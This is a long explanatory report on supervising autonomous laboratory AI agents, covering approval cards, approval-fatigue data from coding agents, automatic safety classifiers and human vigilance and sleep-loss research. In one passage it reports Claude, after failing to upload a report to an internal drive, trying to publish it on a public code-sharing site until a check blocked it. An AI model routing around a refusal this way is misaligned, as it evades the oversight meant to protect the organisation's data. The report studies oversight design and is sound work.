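About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. Because the interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, the new limit went into the campaign record without a new approval card.

Changing the limit this way did no harm. The researcher wanted the change, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections, which the original limit would have allowed. It was still a flaw, because the checks only compare each request with the record. If someone changes the record by another route, the checks will enforce the new number even though it no longer matches what the approver saw. Liu and colleagues designed the system so that the agent could not change its own limits, but in a shared laboratory a colleague or another program with access to the records might change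 them. The obvious fix is an amendment card that shows the old and new values and needs a fresh approval.

Because the agent had instructions to measure every well, the campaign also could not test how effectively it chooses when injections are scarce. The team therefore replayed the stored data through a simulated instrument in 23 campaigns with different injection limits. The agent found the best well in every campaign with a limit of eight or more. It typically reached that well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

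With a limit of 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until its 21st injection. This was a single run, but it suggests that an approver who sets a high limit may also change how the agent searches. The card should probably state whether the priority is to find the best condition quickly or to measure them all.

During the campaign, the Toronto team did not test the emergency stop, the ordinary Stop button, or a condition that would pause the work for human review. The checks do not assess chemical hazards, so an experiment could pass them all and still be dangerous. This gap mattered little here because the agent was measuring samples that people had designed and prepared with the agent, but it would matter much more if the agent chose new reactions for a robot to carry out. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a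 chemical-safety assessment before a person approves the limits.

### The cost of approving all 465 calls

Suppose the researcher had approved every call individually and spent 30 seconds on each:

465 × 30 seconds = 13,950 seconds, or about 3.9 hours

Half a minute per approval is a reasonable guess. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to judge a prompt alone and 33 to 39 seconds when they also had the relevant history. At those speeds, 465 approvals would take between 2.1 and 5 hours.

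Most of that time would be spent on harmless requests. The campaign's timeline shows that the agent submitted 31 injections, including 11 before the campaign was approved. At least nine in ten of its calls therefore did something else, such as reading a record or finding peaks in a chromatogram. Approving only the injections would take about a quarter of an hour.

But even that quarter of an hour would be spread across the run. The researcher would have had to respond to 13 submissions during the 8 hours 27 minutes without a message. If they had been asleep, the agent would have stopped at the first one.

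### Habitual approval in coding agents

The best data on how people respond to many approval requests come from software development. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before running commands or changing files on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

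A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

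Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic used these results to justify a product change that reduces interruptions, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. A chemist with months of work at risk would probably read the prompts more carefully. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is harder to dismiss, since the testers had just as little to lose at the start of a session, although those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others. The Toronto agent made more than nine times that many calls.

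Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let practically any command run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80. Uninformative prompts, such as one that named a script without showing what it would do, contributed in 31, some of which also involved automatic approval.

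Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. A laboratory should therefore be wary of treating a hundred approvals in a row as evidence that the agent deserves more authority.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared several arrangements. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

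| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| AI model clears some actions, person decides the rest | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets general rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Even with a prompt for every action, about 40 percent of the unrequested actions went through. Setting rules in advance did worst, mainly because participants rarely used the rules to allow or forbid actions outright. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. It isn't clear why they were more lenient than the people who had set no rules. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random.

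The Toronto card avoids this problem because a limit of 20 injections settles the matter without another prompt. Anthropic's data offer some further support for approving plans. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the higher rate suggests that they read them.

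### Approval or interruption

Experienced users of coding agents often replace approval with monitoring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, this rose to over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to around 9 percent. (A turn is the agent's stretch of work between one user message and the next.)

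Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, and advises policymakers against requiring human approval for every action. The tester experiment supports that advice. The interruptions are weaker evidence that monitoring makes up for the missing approvals. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, and another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. They show that someone was present, but not how many dangerous actions that person stopped in time.

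Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to correct because, as Anthropic acknowledges, people can test code, compare versions and review the result before release. Only 0.8 percent of the agent actions in its wider sample appeared irreversible. Interrupting a laboratory agent after it has injected the last of a sample cannot recover the material, so approval beforehand matters more for instrument commands than for most edits to code. Anthropic's sample of actions also included requests to move containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. These were among the riskiest groups of actions, although Anthropic could not tell whether the requests were real or simulated.

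Many instruments also work slowly, which should make approval easier. A programmer may face hundreds of prompts in a day, but the Toronto simulation assumed 15 minutes for each injection. At four requests an hour, a person might give each one proper attention. But none of these experiments tested laboratory staff with real instruments, and long gaps between requests make it harder to stay alert.

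Some laboratory work is as fast as coding. QuEra's agent tried roughly 12,500 laser settings, and approving each one would have taken 104 hours at 30 seconds per approval. Individual approval was impractical, and the system could reverse bad settings anyway. Many laboratories could sensibly approve a campaign once and have the agent ask again only before irreversible steps. The campaign card should list those steps so that the approver knows which requests to expect and roughly when.

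### What makes an approval informative

An approval is informative if the person could realistically have decided differently after looking at the request. That depends on the evidence they see, the time they have, the alternatives they are offered and the consequences of refusing.

Hossain and colleagues tested how the evidence shown with a request affects approval, using 960 decisions by 80 volunteers. With a bare prompt, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33 percent. When a fourth display organised the same information around the combined effect of the steps, participants approved 24 percent. This last improvement is uncertain because the groups were small. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests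 with the fullest displays. Half of all the requests in the study were unsafe, which is far more than a laboratory should see.

When an agent asks to use an instrument, the approval prompt should show the exact sample and settings, the approved limit, what earlier steps did to the sample and how much of it will remain. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user can recover from the action. An approver who sees only "Inject well C4" may not know that the injection will use the last of an irreplaceable sample.

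The evidence should come from instruments and logs wherever possible, because the agent's explanation may be mistaken. At Genentech, Claude wrongly diagnosed a software fault. An approval prompt based on that diagnosis would have made another attempt in the same well seem reasonable, whereas a camera image might have shown the foam.

Checking an image or a sample takes time. The people who approved every action in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each, enough to read a sentence but not to look through a log. Laboratories can often give reviewers more time. A researcher can review an overnight campaign the afternoon before, when colleagues are around to answer questions, instead of judging each step during the night.

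There is less direct evidence about showing the approver alternatives. A plain yes-or-no prompt leaves the approver to work out what else the agent could do. For a doubtful measurement, the prompt could offer a repeat on a spare well, a smaller injection or a pause until morning, and list the drawbacks of each. Coding agents already do something like this. In the February study, 35 percent of the times Claude stopped on its own, it did so to let the user choose between approaches.

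A refusal also has to stop the action, because an agent that is refused may try another way to get the same result. Within Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check Anthropic describes blocked the attempt. At Toronto, every route from the agent to the instrument passed through the same checks, so the agent could not get around a refusal by choosing a different tool.

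The approver must also be able to refuse without seriously disrupting the laboratory's work. If refusing would ruin a plate of living cells or make a colleague lose their turn on the instrument, most people will be tempted to approve. The laboratory can reduce that pressure by deciding before the run how to preserve the samples and who may use the instrument while the agent prepares a new plan.

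## Why attention declines during monitoring

A supervisor who approves a campaign in advance then has to watch the run and notice when something goes wrong. The Toronto agent once worked for more than eight hours without a message from the researcher, and anyone watching throughout would have seen mostly routine measurements. People are poor at this kind of work and usually get worse at it within half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They have studied it since the 1940s, but mostly in radar operators, soldiers and students, so its size in an autonomous laboratory is uncertain.

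### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

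Mackworth replaced the radar with a simple clock. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved the same distance every second around a plain white surface and occasionally skipped a step. Participants only had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

The longest watch lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes. Participants who took a 30-minute break after their first half-hour recovered completely.

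Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but they detected many more skips when the call came after an hour and they were encouraged to try harder. It is hard to say whether the interruption or the encouragement helped. Mackworth also warned some participants that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals. This had no effect, which suggests that the interruption mattered more.

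Later experiments found a similar time course. The decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes. But *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which detection falls within three minutes. People watch a stream of pictures and report any that stay on the screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of the usual 800.

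These are group averages. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that a group's smooth curve rarely fits the individuals in it, and some studies find no decline. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a particular supervisor is reliable for exactly 20 minutes.

### Signal detection theory

A supervisor who checks a camera image of each well for bubbles may begin to miss some. The supervisor may have become worse at telling bubbles from reflections, or may be just as good at it but want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent helped bring into vigilance research in the early 1960s, separates the two explanations.

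The theory treats each picture as providing some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty wells provide more on average, but the two kinds overlap because a reflection can look like a bubble. The supervisor reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds some threshold. Two numbers describe the results: the hit rate H, which is the share of faulty wells reported, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of sound wells wrongly reported. From these come sensitivity (d′), or how well the observer tells the two kinds apart, and the response criterion (c), or how much evidence the observer requires:

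d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For instance, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to report.

In the table, a supervisor's hit rate starts at 90 percent and later falls to 70 percent for three different reasons. The table shows H and F to two decimal places, but d′ and c come from the unrounded rates.

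| Situation | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Wants more proof | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.56 | 0.76 |
| Tells faults apart less well | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Looks away for 22% of pictures | 0.70 | 0.08 | 1.94 | 0.45 |

Supervisors can miss the same faults either because they want more proof before reporting or because they can no longer tell bubbles from reflections, and the two problems call for different remedies. A supervisor who wants more proof may report more readily after learning that faults are more common or more serious than they seemed. The same information would only produce more false alarms from a supervisor who can't tell bubbles from reflections, who needs a sharper picture, a reference image or a rest.

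Someone who looks away needs a reason to look back. Their performance figures are also misleading, because they make the person seem both less sensitive and more cautious, when the person is as capable as before whenever they look. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn that periods without responses are hard to distinguish from a combination of lower sensitivity and greater caution.

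Laboratories often record missed faults but not false alarms, especially if a supervisor can dismiss a doubt by glancing at another camera. Without a record of false alarms, nobody can calculate sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c).

### Why rare faults make people cautious

An observer who becomes more cautious may be behaving sensibly. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives a formula for the best threshold:

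β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] / [V(H) + C(M)]

Here P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities of a sound well and a faulty one. V is the value of a correct answer, either leaving a sound well alone (CR) or catching a faulty one (H), and C is the cost of a false alarm (FA) or a miss (M). β is how many times more likely a faulty well should be than a sound one to produce the evidence before the observer reports a fault. In the standard version of the theory, β is related to the criterion c by ln β = c × d′.

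If one well in 100 is faulty, both kinds of correct decision are equally valuable, and both kinds of error are equally harmful, β is 99. For a supervisor with the starting sensitivity of 2.56, this means a criterion of about 1.79. They would catch only 30 percent of the faults and raise a false alarm on about one sound well in a thousand. This criterion minimizes total mistakes because sound wells are so common that even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

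In a laboratory, a miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and correct answers carry no extra value, β falls to 1 and the supervisor should report readily enough to catch 90 percent of faults. An overnight cell culture that took months to prepare could easily justify reporting that readily. A supervisor who has unconsciously adjusted to the rarity of faults, without considering the harm a miss would do, will be too reluctant to report them.

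Experiments support the idea that people adjust in this way. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2 to 36 percent between conditions. Klein and Feltmate report that people made more hits and more false alarms when larger disks were common. Their sensitivity did not change during the watch, but they became more cautious about reporting a larger disk, especially when these were rare.

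People often start monitoring with the expectation of too many signals, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the number of real signals. An analysis of 30 studies found strong support for this pattern. Gawron describes how it could become a vicious circle: a cautious observer misses weak signals, concludes that signals are rarer than they are, and becomes more cautious.

Studies point to different answers about how many faults to include in training. Gawron reports that new operators' performance declined less if their training included few signals, which gave them realistic expectations. The National Academies, however, cite several studies in which people trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, regardless of how often signals later appeared. Both could be true if training with frequent signals raises initial performance, leaving more room for decline. A new supervisor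 probably needs plenty of examples to learn what a fault looks like, followed by practice at a realistic rate.

### Lost sensitivity or lapses

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers also become less sensitive during a watch. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory.

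Parasuraman tested the idea with sounds presented 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listeners had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the information they needed. Others had to detect a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, which is consistent with listeners becoming more cautious about reporting a tone. Sensitivity fell only when listeners had to remember the usual loudness at the faster rate.

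The largest collection of evidence, from See and colleagues (1995), suggests a broader loss. It combines 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of those conditions. The average fall from the first period of a watch to the last, divided by a measure of the variation in the data, was 0.71.

Event rate and memory affected the loss, but in a more complicated way than Parasuraman had proposed. When a task required remembering a physical standard such as brightness, the predicted loss rose from nearly zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. But the largest average loss, 0.91, came from seven conditions with slow events and no standard to remember.

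Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments comes from the way researchers calculate it. Many tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms, so the measured false-alarm rate has little or no room to fall. For example, suppose an observer with a steady d′ of 4 becomes more cautious, and hits drop from 90 to 70 percent. The true false-alarm rate falls from about 0.3 percent to 0.03 percent, but in a block of 100 harmless events the experimenter will probably count no false alarms at either time. The calculated d′ then falls by about 0.76, even though only the observer's criterion has changed.

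Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. One group's stream also included names of creatures without four legs, which were similar enough to the targets to cause false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers analysed all the words, but not when they compared the targets with only these similar words. The shift towards caution appeared in both analyses.

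Fraulini et al. (2017) replied that this kind of task is unsuitable for measuring changes in sensitivity and bias. Klein and Feltmate also think the critique ignores large parts of the literature, although they accept that very low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity seem to fall when it has not.

Newer experiments avoid the problem by varying the strength of the signal. Researchers plot how often people report a signal against how strong it is. Growing caution shifts this curve towards stronger signals, while lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses in attention lower the top of the curve, because people who aren't paying attention miss even obvious signals.

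*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence for all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied it to data from 553 people doing a different task and found growing caution and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. In McCarley's later *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026), people's caution, lapses and guessing changed during the watch, but their sensitivity did not. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used the picture-duration task and also found no loss of sensitivity.

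Caution and lapses therefore seem to be the more common problems, although sensitivity may still fall in fast tasks that rely heavily on memory. Laboratories can guard against this loss of sensitivity fairly easily by showing a reference well beside the current one, so the supervisor doesn't have to remember what a normal well looks like.

A fault message that stays on the screen until someone acknowledges it can help with lapses of attention, because an operator who was looking elsewhere can still see it when they look back. A sharper image would not help in that case. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that persist. This is encouraging for lasting laboratory faults, such as a jammed rack, but a brief pressure spike or a bubble passing through a tube may leave nothing to see unless the software records it.

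### Overload, boredom and motivation

Psychologists have several explanations for why attention slips, and these point to different ways of designing a supervisor's job.

One group argues that monitoring is exhausting because it draws on a limited supply of mental resources that people can't replenish during the watch. Grier et al. (2003) note that people who perform these tedious tasks report a high mental workload. Stress hormones rise too, and in one 40-minute watch cited by the National Academies, self-reported fatigue increased by 120 percent. Many experiments have also found that attention declines faster when the task is harder.

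But "resources" is a vague term, and a depleted supply should not recover as soon as the telephone rings. Some researchers suggest that the brain keeps a reserve of stored fuel for short bursts of effort. Such a reserve could explain the sudden recovery, but Hemmerich and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to show that fuel supply causes the decline in attention.

Others attribute the decline to boredom. They argue that monotony gives people little reason to stay engaged, so their minds wander. People sometimes do better when the task is more varied or they have a second task, which supports this explanation. The high workload ratings seem to conflict with it, although people could find it tiring to keep bringing their attention back to something dull.

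*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) tested 310 students on a ten-minute task. The students pressed a key for every digit except 3 and occasionally answered a question about where their attention was. From the first third of the task to the last, their accuracy score fell by about 7 percent and their mind-wandering ratings rose by 26 percent. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes.

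That is a moderately strong association, but it can't establish that mind wandering caused the errors. The task is also a poor match for monitoring because it required almost constant key presses. Students who said they were motivated or interested had a smaller increase in mind wandering and kept their response times steadier, but their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's.

A third explanation is motivational. People may keep weighing the benefit of watching against other things they could be doing or thinking about, and put in less effort when watching seems less worthwhile. This fits the sudden improvement after Mackworth's telephone call and the brief improvements from rewards in later experiments. It fits the wartime operators less well, since they had much to gain by finding submarines. Gawron notes that new operators decline more than experienced ones, even though the new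 operators often seem more motivated.

The editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) concludes that no single explanation is enough and that several of these processes probably interact. The clearest implication for designing a supervisor's job is to avoid both low and high mental load. One study found that performance held steady at an intermediate load but declined when the load was low or high. Later work has not always repeated this result, so nobody can yet specify how much other work a supervisor should have.

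### From the clock to the laboratory dashboard

Mackworth's pointer moved 3,600 times an hour. The Toronto team assumed 15 minutes per injection in its simulations, or four an hour, so the loss of sensitivity that comes with fast events should be much less likely. But the wait between faults is far longer. Two of the 28 Toronto wells gave no usable data. At 15 minutes a well, that would be one failure every three and a half hours, compared with one skip every hundred seconds on the clock. A supervisor could go a whole morning without seeing a failure, even though failures made up a larger share of events in Toronto than on the clock.

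Some psychologists doubt that the standard experiments apply to ordinary work. Peter Hancock argues that attention declines because people are forced to watch something that doesn't interest them. Hemmerich and colleagues cite similar failures in automated driving and military surveillance, so the problem isn't confined to artificial tasks. But they also cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time, perhaps because a missed cancer matters more than a missed clock jump. Scientists care about the results of their own experiments, so their attention may decline less than a student volunteer's.

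A dashboard also shows many things at once. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people watched three displays, and their detection declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. A steady detection rate can therefore be misleading, because a supervisor who misses a quarter of all faults from start to finish shows no decline.

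Supervisors usually have other work to do. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people detect targets while doing a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes. Performance declined at different times depending on what the researchers measured and how quickly the targets came, so measuring only one task could miss a decline in the other.

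*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* gives some reason for optimism about dashboards that require people to read and interpret information. In a cognitive monitoring task, people lapsed more often over time, but the effects on their answers were modest and partly cancelled out.

For many supervisors, the main risk is that they are not looking when a fault occurs. If a researcher glances at the dashboard every half-hour between other jobs, a fault that lasts three minutes has about a 10 percent chance of being visible during a glance. A lasting fault will go unseen for 15 minutes on average. In that time, the agent at Genentech that kept retrying in a foaming well could have made the foam considerably worse. Concentrating harder during each glance would not change these figures, so the interval between glances should depend on how quickly a fault can do damage.

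### Feedback and planted faults

In the first experiments, Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline in attention. Later studies have found that training with feedback improves detection. Feedback is difficult to give in a laboratory because people learn about a missed fault much later, if ever.

To counter this decline in attention, airport screening software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, then tells the screener whether they caught each one. A laboratory could similarly insert a recorded image of foam or a drifting temperature trace into a supervisor's display. Anthropic's research vendor used a version of this method once, when it planted a dangerous command in an approval prompt.

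Planted faults should also make people less cautious, because they make signals more common. For the supervisor with a sensitivity of 2.56 and equal stakes, raising the share of apparent faults from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 would lower the best criterion from 1.79 to 0.86. The hit rate would rise from 30 to 66 percent, and the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1.6 percent. These are theoretical predictions, and real people may adjust less. When experimenters raised the share of signals partway through a watch, observers became less cautious, as predicted, and their performance declined less. Changing the share between sessions had no significant effect.

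Gawron compares planted signals to crying wolf, because they can give operators a false picture of the system. Irrelevant signals can also greatly slow people's responses to real ones. A supervisor who has seen nine planted faults might assume that the tenth is another test and delay checking it.

Laboratories can reduce this risk by showing test faults only on the display, without changing the equipment or its records. The supervisor should respond to every fault as if it were real, and the software should identify a test fault as soon as the supervisor reports it, before anyone stops the run or discards a sample. Testing should pause whenever a real fault is present.

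Planted faults also show how well supervision is working. If a supervisor catches 14 of 20, the measured hit rate is 70 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. Combining results across a team would narrow this range. The planted faults need to vary in difficulty, because a supervisor who catches every obvious jam may still miss slow drift.

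### Breaks, rotation and second observers

Experiments strongly support rest as a remedy for declining attention. Mackworth found that people recovered fully after a half-hour break. In a later clock experiment, interrupting people for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in both detection and response speed. According to Noyes, Mackworth's successful remedies also included shorter working periods, feedback and, for short-term use, amphetamines.

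Short pauses are easy to provide, but longer ones require someone else to cover the display. Mackworth's results suggest that two people could alternate every half-hour, which would divide an eight-hour night into 16 turns. In a more realistic task, a three-hour simulation of sentry duty, soldiers became slower to spot targets over time, and the researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less. Very short turns could also cause problems, because each handover takes time while the new supervisor learns what the agent has been doing.

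Having two people watch together has produced inconsistent results. The National Academies cite several experiments in which teams did better than individuals, one in which they did no better, and one in which they did worse. In another, a companion improved a person's performance only if the companion could see how well that person was doing. Two people who each catch 70 percent of faults would together catch 91 percent if their misses were independent. But if each assumes that the other is watching, the second person may add very little.

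Continuous rotation is also expensive, and laboratories automate partly so that nobody has to stay overnight. Laboratories may find it more practical to reserve close watching for the steps that can't be undone. If the campaign card lists these steps, the laboratory can schedule a rested person to watch each one for 15 or 20 minutes, and let software record the routine work in between. If one of them would fall at three in the morning, the laboratory could delay it until the afternoon, as long as the samples will keep.

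## Fatigue from lost sleep, night work and long hours

A supervisor who takes over a display at three in the morning may already be impaired by fatigue from lost sleep. Only sleep relieves this fatigue, whereas the vigilance decrement affects even rested people and eases after a break. Sleep loss also worsens the vigilance decrement by making performance fall faster during a task, as Lim and Dinges explain in *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention*.

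Some writers use "fatigue" for both the vigilance decrement and the effects of lost sleep. Hod (2026), in *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks*, attributes the decrement to "cognitive fatigue". The distinction matters in a laboratory because two people who swap places every half-hour can counter the decrement, but swapping does much less if both have been awake since six the previous morning.

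Fatigue itself has several causes:

- **Sleep loss.** A person may miss a whole night or sleep too little for many nights in a row.
- **Time of day.** The body clock lowers alertness at night. For someone who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., the low point usually falls between 3 and 5 a.m.
- **Hours on shift.** Performance can worsen over a long working day even after a good night's sleep.
- **Prolonged mental effort.** Several hours of difficult analysis can tire a well-rested person at midday.
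- **Grogginess on waking.** Sleep researchers call this sleep inertia. It can affect people who have slept well.

A researcher who analyses data all day, goes to bed late after a week of short nights and gets a fault message at 4 a.m. could have all five at once. The causes are also hard to separate in accident figures. *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day* cites an elevenfold higher risk of a fatal motorway crash at 4 a.m. than during the day, but many drivers at that hour have also been awake a long time.

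### How researchers measure sleepiness

The standard tool is the psychomotor vigilance test. A person watches a small rectangle on a dark screen for ten minutes. At random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, a millisecond counter appears in the rectangle, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible to stop it. People barely improve with practice, so researchers can repeat the test every few hours.

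Sleep-deprived people respond more slowly on average. They also have more lapses, defined in the test as responses that take longer than half a second, and they press the button more often when no counter is showing. Lim and Dinges attribute this to competition between the drive to fall asleep and the effort to stay alert. Performance becomes erratic, so a tired supervisor might read one camera image perfectly and miss the next.

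The test is relevant to laboratories even though a half-second delay, which could kill a driver, would rarely matter to someone watching a plate reader. People who lapse more often also tend to lapse for longer, and some of the longest gaps are brief episodes of sleep. The test is less informative about judgement. Lim and Dinges note that performance often suffers less on complex tasks than on dull ones, possibly because complex tasks hold a tired person's attention better.

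### Long days compared with alcohol

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, compared the effects of staying awake with those of drinking alcohol, a comparison safety campaigns have used ever since. Forty volunteers took a hand-eye coordination test repeatedly during 28 hours awake and, on another occasion, while drinking alcohol. After around 18 hours awake, they did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in Australia.

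In *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison using eight tests. The participants were 20 long-haul truck drivers and 19 other people from the transport industry and the army. Each stayed awake for 28 hours in one session and drank measured doses of alcohol in another. On most tests, performance matched that at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent after 17 to 19 hours awake, and the 0.1 percent level after 18 to 20. In other experiments, performance matched the 0.1 percent level later, after 20 to 25 hours.

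The averages make the effect look more uniform than it was because they include only participants whose scores crossed the alcohol benchmark between 7 p.m. and 5 a.m. On some measures, fewer than half did. The average number of hours awake therefore applies only to people who deteriorated that much. Participants were also awake into the night, so the body clock contributed to the decline, although the first effects appeared well before its low point.

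One of the eight tests was Mackworth's clock, the closest of them to watching a dashboard. Between about 13 and 23 hours awake, participants' responses to the clock slowed by 57 percent, their misses rose by more than 40 percent and their false alarms tripled. More misses together with more false alarms point to lower sensitivity (d′) instead of growing caution, so telling an exhausted supervisor that faults are common would probably not help. (Very late responses may have counted as both, which would exaggerate the loss.)

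Sleep loss had no measurable effect on the visual search and logical reasoning tests. A researcher who has been awake for 20 hours may still be able to follow an argument about a chromatogram but be poorly suited to watching for pressure spikes.

### Two weeks of short nights

Few supervisors stay awake for 28 hours, but many sleep six hours a night during a busy campaign. In a laboratory experiment published in 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues randomly assigned 35 healthy adults to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed for 14 nights. Another 13 went three nights without sleep.

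Attention and working memory got steadily worse in the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, while the 8-hour group showed no reliable decline. *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, from soon.works, points out that the 6-hour group ended with deficits equal to one night without sleep. People often misquote the result for six-hour nights as "up to 2 nights", a figure the study's abstract gives for six hours or less.

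The researchers found that lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. For a person awake w hours a day for n days, that total is:

excess wakefulness = n × (w − 15.84)

If time in bed counts as sleep, two weeks of six-hour nights give 14 × (18 − 15.84), or about 30 hours of excess wakefulness. Four-hour nights give about 58 hours, and eight-hour nights give about 2. Staying up for 40 hours, and so missing one night, gives about 24. Small daily shortages therefore add up, though people vary around the formula. Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, found evidence that some people are consistently more vulnerable to sleep loss than others.

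A shorter experiment had a similar result. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), 66 volunteers spent 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours a night in bed for a week, and lapses in the 3-hour group increased steadily throughout.

Participants in the two-week experiment were poor judges of their own condition. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then barely changed while their performance kept falling, and the ratings did not differ clearly between the 4-hour and 6-hour groups. People seem to judge their condition much better after a single sleepless night. Williamson and colleagues' participants rated their tiredness at 22 out of 100 at the start and 79 at the end. Asking people whether they are fit to do a task may therefore work after one sleepless night but fail in the second week of a campaign.

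In a driving simulation reported in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, sleep-deprived participants felt less impaired after drinking coffee, but their driving had become worse.

### Woken to restart a run

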